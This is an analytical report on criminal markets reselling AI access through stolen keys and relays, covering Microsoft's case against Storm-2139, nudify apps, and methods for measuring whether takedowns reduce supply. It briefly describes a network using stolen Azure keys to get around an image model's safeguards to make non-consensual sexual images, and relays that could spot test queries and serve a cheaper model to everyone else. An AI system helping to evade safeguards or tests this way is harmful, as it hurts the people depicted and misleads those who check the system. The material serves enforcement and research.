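Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users, who used them to make images. Members collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), they used stolen Azure keys to reach OpenAI's image model and get around its safeguards. They allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who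 had not consented.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants:

| Defendant | Alias | Apparent location | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Fiz | Iran | Controlled an image-making program, its website and stolen keys |
| Ricky Yuen | cg-dot | Hong Kong | Maintained relay software adapted for Google's cloud |
| Alan Krysiak | Drago | United Kingdom | Had relay addresses, stolen credentials and adapted relay software |
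| Phát Phùng Tấn | Asakuri | Vietnam | Had relay addresses, stolen credentials and adapted relay software |

Microsoft also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but did not name them publicly. It dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing criminal referrals in the US and abroad. Three of the unnamed users had apparently made no images that broke Microsoft's rules. This fits evidence from other relays that many customers only want access to a model.

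An American court could act against the network because it relied on American companies. One of its web addresses ended in .org and another in .net, and the organisations that run those endings are in Virginia. Some of its traffic passed through an Amazon server there. A careful operator can move to foreign suppliers, as the booters began to do.

The members' reactions suggest that the case damaged trust between them. They speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One sender claimed that a relay had more than 3,500 users and might be stealing millions from Azure. That sender may have been trying to deflect blame, and the user count doesn't show how many paid. Others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs, so companies that bring such cases need to plan for their staff's safety.

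Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let it seize the website. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) also reports the seizure order but no later ruling. If the defendants don't respond, the court can grant Microsoft a default judgment. The same court's *Order* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment in an earlier case, along with a permanent injunction against two unnamed defendants. Collecting damages from people in Iran or Vietnam would be much harder than winning such a judgment.

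Microsoft describes the seizure as an effective disruption and a strong deterrent, but it gives no figures for the network's sales or use of stolen keys before and after. The wider trade continued. In February 2025, a month after the seizure became public, the relay that Sysdig studied was selling access to stolen keys for $30 a month.

Microsoft has published a better measurement for Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft reported that sign-ups to its own services fell by about 60% immediately after it seized the group's websites in December 2023. It had been identifying a similar share of sign-ups as abusive, so the seizure may have stopped most of the abusive ones. But this doesn't show how long the effect lasted, and the merchants of fake Twitter accounts were selling new ones within two weeks of a similar action. Microsoft later asked for a default judgment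 in the Storm-1152 case too, in its *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*.

Microsoft went further against Fox Tempest, a service that helped criminals disguise malicious software as legitimate programs. It seized the service's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline, according to Piracy Monitor's *Fox Tempest malware-signing service taken down by Microsoft*. Internetcases' *Computer Crime* reports that the group had also created more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft customer accounts. Disabling machines and accounts as well as a website gives an operator much more to rebuild. An AI provider could similarly revoke a relay's stolen keys on the day police seize the relay's address.

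### "Nudify" apps and websites

Nudify services use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image. Many are available as apps from Apple's and Google's stores, which help customers find the app, deliver it and take the payment. When a store removes an app, the seller loses all three services at once. A website operator gets hosting, logins, advertising and payment processing separately, so it can lose one supplier and keep the others while it finds a replacement.

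Estimates of revenue from "nudify" apps vary widely. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, which put the two companies' combined revenue from these apps at $3.9 billion. But the apps include Grok, which people pay for mainly for other reasons, so the figure is a poor measure of the market for fake nudes.

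InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, thought Apple and Google had probably earned "millions of dollars" in commissions. If the commissions came to $2 million and the stores took their usual 15% to 30%, customers would have spent between $6.7 million and $13.3 million. That total would include purchases of other features in the same apps. An investigator would need the stores' sales records for specific features to make a better estimate.

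In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters concerning 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, 2026, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*). Chiu gave the companies 28 days to respond and warned of civil penalties. The letters put pressure on two companies with a great deal to lose, whereas to sue the developers he would first have had to find them.

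Apple responded within days, telling TechCrunch that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. In *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, Pal (2026) also attributes the removals to the legal threat. But the letters covered only a small part of the problem. Sherman cites a later *Wired* investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make such images, about thirty times as many as Chiu had named.

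According to *Wired*, many of these apps looked like ordinary AI apps. Disguise helps a developer get past an app store's reviewers, but it also hides the feature from customers who search for it. The developer then has to advertise elsewhere, which raises the cost of finding customers. In April, the Tech Transparency Project accused the stores of steering users towards nudify apps, so the stores can raise that cost further by changing their search results and recommendations.

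Police have mostly seized websites that publish fake nudes, rather than services that make them. In June 2026, the US Justice Department seized several sites that showed famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September, Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 more, which showed about 1,200 people (gen-ai.news, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). These seizures make the images harder to find, which matters to the people in them. But they don't directly raise the cost of running a nudify app, so they don't count as a reduction in the supply of such apps.

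Overly broad laws against nudify tools can also affect lawful images. In a post collected in *Nudification stories* (Masnick and Moody), Masnick accepts that states have reason to stop people from making fake nudes without consent. But he criticises Minnesota's law because its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and it applies even when the person pictured has agreed. To comply with such a law, a company might block harmless photo editing along with the abuse.

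## Measuring whether supply fell

An analyst needs earlier figures to judge an intervention like Microsoft's seizure of Storm-2139's website, so anyone planning one should start measuring several months beforehand.

### What to record before acting

An analyst should choose a fixed list of sellers and record the same things about them every week:

| Measure | What to record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
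| Price per official dollar | What each seller's customers pay | Mixing currencies, or flat plans with per-use prices |
| Key lifetime | The share of newly stolen keys that still work after 1, 7 and 30 days | Averaging only the keys that have stopped working |
| Sellers and uptime | Which sellers answer a test request, and roughly how big each one is | Counting brand names |
| Verified model quality | Scores on a fixed set of questions | Trusting the advertised model name |
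| Time to recover | Days until the other measures return to their earlier trends | Stopping the clock when a website reopens |

Suppose a provider announces faster revocation on 1 June and checks the results on 30 June. Any key that thieves first used in June and that has already stopped working must have lasted less than a month, so the average lifetime of these keys will look short even if revocation is no faster than before.

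The number of sellers is a poor measure of supply because a hobbyist and a wholesaler each count as one. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market that is consolidating around a few established sellers but shows no sign of slowing, so the number of sellers could fall while sales grow. Reopening is similarly a poor sign of recovery, since many seized booters reopened with far fewer visitors.

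SOCRadar advises companies to send their AI suppliers questions with known answers and compare the results with the official model's. The same test can correct a relay's advertised price for the use of cheaper models. Suppose a customer pays $14 for $100 of use at official prices, but the relay sends half the requests to a model that costs a tenth as much. The customer receives use worth $55, so the real price is about 25 cents per official dollar, about 80% more than the advertised 14 cents.

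Analysts should record list prices too. If a provider halves its list prices and relays still charge 14 cents per dollar of usage at list price, the customer gets twice as many tokens for the same money.

### Interrupted time-series analysis

An interrupted time-series analysis projects the trend from before an intervention and compares the projection with what happened afterwards. The usual model is:

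Price in week t = α + βt + A × [γ + δ(t − T)]

Here α is the starting level, β is the weekly trend before the intervention, γ is the change in level, and δ is the change in slope. The variable A is 0 before the intervention and 1 from week T, the first week after it.

Suppose the relay price of one company's models starts near 15 cents per official dollar and falls by 0.1 cents a week. After week 10, the company closes a large pool of accounts. The price jumps 3 cents above the old trend, then starts falling by 0.3 cents a week:

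| Week | Price the old trend predicts | Actual price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.0 cents | 14.0 cents | 0 |
| 11 | 13.9 cents | 16.9 cents | +3.0 cents |
| 16 | 13.4 cents | 15.4 cents | +2.0 cents |
| 21 | 12.9 cents | 13.9 cents | +1.0 cent |
| 26 | 12.4 cents | 12.4 cents | 0 |

The change in level (γ) is 3 cents and the change in slope (δ) is −0.2 cents a week, so the effect disappears after 15 weeks. A simple comparison of averages would show a rise of only 0.2 cents, from 14.45 cents in the first ten weeks to 14.65 cents in the next 16.

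Something else could have raised the price in week 11, such as a change in the exchange rate. A comparison series helps rule this out. If the relay price of a rival company's models also jumped by 1 cent above its trend that week, the best estimate of the initial effect would be 2 cents. But if the intervention itself raised the price of the rival's models by sending customers to them, subtracting the 1 cent would understate its effect. A safer comparison is a product that is sold in the same currency and through the same payment methods, but that these customers are unlikely to switch to.

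Real prices are much noisier than these. Collier and colleagues had almost three years of weekly attack counts for their booter study. Prices in neighbouring weeks also tend to be similar, so a model that treats each week as independent will overstate the certainty of the result. The analyst should write down the date and the measures before the intervention, to avoid searching afterwards for a series that happened to move.

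The method also works poorly for a gradual change. Anthropic's identity checks apply only to selected users, so their full effect on relays would not have appeared in any single week. A provider could make its policy easier to evaluate by introducing it in different countries on different dates.

### When a price rise means success

Outsiders rarely know how much a relay sells, but they can usually see its price. If the price rises while demand stays the same, the most likely explanation is that access has become harder to supply. Some buyers will then buy less, even if outsiders can't count the lost sales.

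That conclusion depends on demand staying the same:

| Price | Sales | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fall | Supply fell |
| Rises | Rise | Demand rose |
| Falls | Fall | Demand fell |
| Falls | Rise | Supply rose |

Attempts to block customers can increase demand for relays. According to the personal blog gogoduck912, demand for middlemen jumped when OpenAI blocked China in July 2024. A higher relay price after such a block could mean sellers were doing better.

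A fall in demand can hide a fall in supply by pushing the price back down. Suppose revoked keys raise the price from 14 cents to 18, and warnings then frighten away half the buyers. Sellers whose keys might stop working tomorrow may cut the price back to 14 cents to use them up. Sales would have halved with no overall change in price. A cheaper official plan or a better open-weight model could also reduce demand, without any action against sellers.

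### What a price index for resold access needs

Researchers have already built a good price index for one of the relay operator's inputs, SMS verification, which uses a phone number to receive a sign-up code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces this index of vendors' prices. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK.

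The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that the team ranked 17 vendors by web traffic and chose from the top ten, favouring those with open data and comparable quality. A program collects each vendor's prices and stock of available verifications for 546 platforms, including OpenAI. The average gives more weight to prices from vendors with more stock. An unusual price from a vendor with little stock therefore has little effect on the average, but a vendor can gain influence over the index by listing stock it doesn't have.

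Stock figures help distinguish a fall in supply from a fall in demand, since unsold stock should build up when buyers leave. They also show when a product has disappeared. In September 2025, after Russia banned third-party account registration, vendors suspended verifications that used Russian numbers but kept selling those that used numbers from other countries. A price index alone would have had no Russian price to record.

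The researchers also tested whether the verifications worked. For American Facebook accounts, 21% succeeded at one large provider and over 90% at another. If both charged $0.26 and gave no refunds, a working verification would cost $1.24 at the first and less than $0.29 at the second. The researchers found that demand affected prices too. In the month before national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns needed local numbers.

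Britain's ban on SIM farms, banks of SIM cards that can supply these numbers in bulk, could provide a test of the index. The UK government said the ban would start six months after the bill received Royal Assent. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) dates Royal Assent to 29 April 2026, so the ban was due in late October. However, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255* (2026) leaves most starting dates to government regulations, so an analyst should confirm the actual date. The Cambridge announcement wrongly says the UK passed the law in April 2025. An analyst who used that date would look for an effect about 18 months before the ban was due.

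Even a clear success might not matter to AI resellers. If the price of a British number doubled to $0.20, an account that costs a relay $7 would cost $7.10, and k would rise from 7 cents to 7.1 cents. The index would show a 100% increase in an input that makes up about 1% of the account's cost.

Public lists of relays come closer to measuring the resale price itself. Qian says community lists rank the prominent relays by current price and uptime, while many smaller ones come and go. The anonymous operators of one public ranking also test whether relays supply the advertised model and count tokens honestly, but they don't publish their scoring weights. The main ranking leaves out any relay with fewer than three tests, so it will tend to miss short-lived sellers. A relay that recognises the test requests could also send them to the genuine model and give everyone else a cheaper one.

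An investigator who uses such lists should save a copy every day and track each seller separately. If four relays charge 8, 10, 14 and 16 cents, the average is 12. When the two cheapest close, the average rises to 15, even though neither remaining seller has raised its price.

### What the other indicators miss

Laws differ between countries, so the last column is only a starting point for legal advice:

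| Indicator | What it misses | Who can normally collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Public relay prices | Private deals, sales and quality | Anyone, within the website's terms |
| Honeypots | Attacks on systems unlike the decoy, and sales | The decoy's owner, within privacy and interception law |
| Planted keys | Keys that thieves get in other ways, and sales | The account owner, with the provider's agreement |
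| Test purchases | Other customers, and sellers who avoid strangers | Police, or researchers with legal and ethical approval, since a suspected criminal gets the money |
| Provider abuse records | Undetected abuse, and abuse at other companies | The provider, which needs a lawful basis to share personal data |
| Forum counts | Sales and private conversations | Anyone for public posts, but entering closed forums under a false identity may need police authority |

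Honeypot traffic needs sorting by attacker, as it did in Pillar Security's study. Planted keys are better for measuring speed. If researchers publish identical keys in the same places each month, they can see whether thieves find them sooner and how long providers take to react. The amount of use is harder to interpret. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* describes one leaked OpenAI key that thieves used for more than 100 million tokens and says such leaks cost "millions", but at $15 per million tokens, 100 million tokens would cost $1,500. A hard cap on a planted key limits how much crime researchers pay for, but also how much they can learn about total use.

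Providers have the best records of how criminals use their models, but the number of cases they find depends on how hard they look. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts from Anthropic's investigations of AI-assisted hacking. If Anthropic doubled its team of investigators and found 1,600 such accounts the next year, that would not show that abuse had doubled. A provider can reduce this problem by running the same detection software on old and new records and having staff check a random sample of accounts from each period.

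### Bitsight's count of 16 forums

Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Pogorelec reports that AI-related discussion rose by 45%, mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7%, and mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. These figures measure discussion, so they are not enough to conclude that AI services grew rapidly, that WormGPT declined slowly or that ransomware collapsed.

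None of these figures measures supply. A mention can be an advertisement, a complaint, a joke or a news story. One advertisement may bring in a thousand customers or none, and a seller with enough regular customers can stop advertising. The WormGPT customer database leaked on 10 February, at the start of the study. Discussion of the leak could have raised the early count, so some of the later fall may just be people losing interest in the leak.

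Bitsight sensibly compared the AI figures with ordinary crime vocabulary, including phishing, mentions of which fell by 8.5%. But the result for branded chatbots depends heavily on which comparison the analyst chooses:

| Branded chatbot mentions compared with | Change |
|---|---|
| Their own earlier number | −8.7% |
| Phishing mentions | −0.2% |
| All AI-related discussion | −37% |
| Ransomware mentions | +79% |

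The ransomware figure is probably the least reliable, since the researchers think takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall. *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* (Gibson, 2026) describes revived versions of BreachForums competing with copies and other platforms. When a forum closes and its members go elsewhere, a count that covers a fixed group of forums falls even if nobody has left the trade. Counts of attacks are a better measure, although they have gaps too. Cybersecurity Dive reports that ransomware groups claimed 6,883 attacks in 2025, nearly a fifth more than in 2024. Bitsight recorded a 41% fall in data breaches in 2025 but thought gaps in reporting were a likely cause.

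Discussion of AI can grow for reasons unrelated to sellers. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) reports a jump in forum posts from December 2025 to January 2026 and attributes it to the release of several major models. An evaluation of a crackdown that winter would have had to separate the crackdown's effect from that of the releases. Old posts also keep circulating. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* found a ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023 on a forum. And keyword searches pick up irrelevant material, as Bitsight acknowledges in *AI Man-in-the-Middle*.

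Definitions also vary widely. BI.ZONE analysed about 7,400 posts, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted more than 22 million in the first half of 2026. Forums are still useful for finding new sellers, prices and outage announcements, which investigators can then check in other ways.

### Detecting displacement

Sellers and buyers who lose one source of access may move to open-weight models, closed channels or another provider. Each move leaves different evidence.

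Use of open-weight models was already growing, so an increase after an intervention doesn't prove displacement. Bitsight saw mentions of these models climb sharply, and ReliaQuest found criminals choosing mainstream and uncensored open-weight models over branded chatbots. But in early 2026 Check Point Research found that self-hosting was still limited in practice because local models underperformed. The analyst should project the existing growth forward and count only use above that projection as displacement. Fingerprinting the same sellers' models before and after the intervention would show whether the sellers had switched models.

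That test misses people who run a model on their own computer, which Flashpoint says individual criminals increasingly do. They neither buy nor sell access, so relay sales could fall without any fall in crime. Police can look for this kind of use by recording which AI models they find on suspects' devices.

If sellers move to closed channels, public advertisements should fall without a drop in the use of stolen keys. If a provider sees as much use of stolen keys as before, the sellers have probably just become harder to find. Sellers may also invite test buyers they already trust to the new channel.

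Users who lose access to one provider can switch to another within days. The Information reports that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced its ID policy, and was using OpenAI's Codex by the weekend. OpenAI also bars customers in China but did not require ID. The co-founder was not sure the policy was the cause, and one case can't show how many people moved. To find out, providers would have to compare their records. Suppose stolen and fraudulent use falls by 100,000 official dollars a week at one company, but rises 30,000 above trend at its rivals and 20,000 on self-hosted services. The net fall is 50,000, half of what the first company would report on its own.

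### Comparing the costs

An intervention can raise criminals' costs and still be a bad idea if it costs everyone else more. Suppose a provider adds a sign-up check that raises the cost of a farmed account from $7 to $9, which is all a relay keeps from selling its $100 credit. Before the check, relays opened 20,000 accounts a month. Afterwards they open 5,000, and 300,000 honest customers each spend three minutes on the check. The monthly costs and savings might be:

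| Who | Effect | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Relay operators | Lose $2 on each of 20,000 accounts, through higher costs or lost sales | $40,000 cost |
| Honest customers | Lose three minutes each, valued at $20 an hour | $300,000 cost |
| Provider | Pays for the check and for appeals | $50,000 cost |
| Provider | Avoids supplying $1.5 million of credit, at a computing cost of 30 cents per official dollar | $450,000 saving |

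Honest customers and the provider bear almost nine times as much cost as the criminals. But the aim is to prevent abuse, and the provider saves $400,000 after paying for the check. Including its customers' lost time, which doesn't appear in its accounts, reduces the net benefit to $100,000.

Displacement can turn the gain into a loss. If half the 15,000 missing accounts reappear at a rival with similar computing costs, the rival loses $225,000 a month. The provider still saves $400,000, but everyone except the criminals is, combined, $125,000 a month worse off. The check would then be worthwhile only if it prevented at least $125,000 a month of other harm, such as fraud that criminals would have committed with the access they lost.
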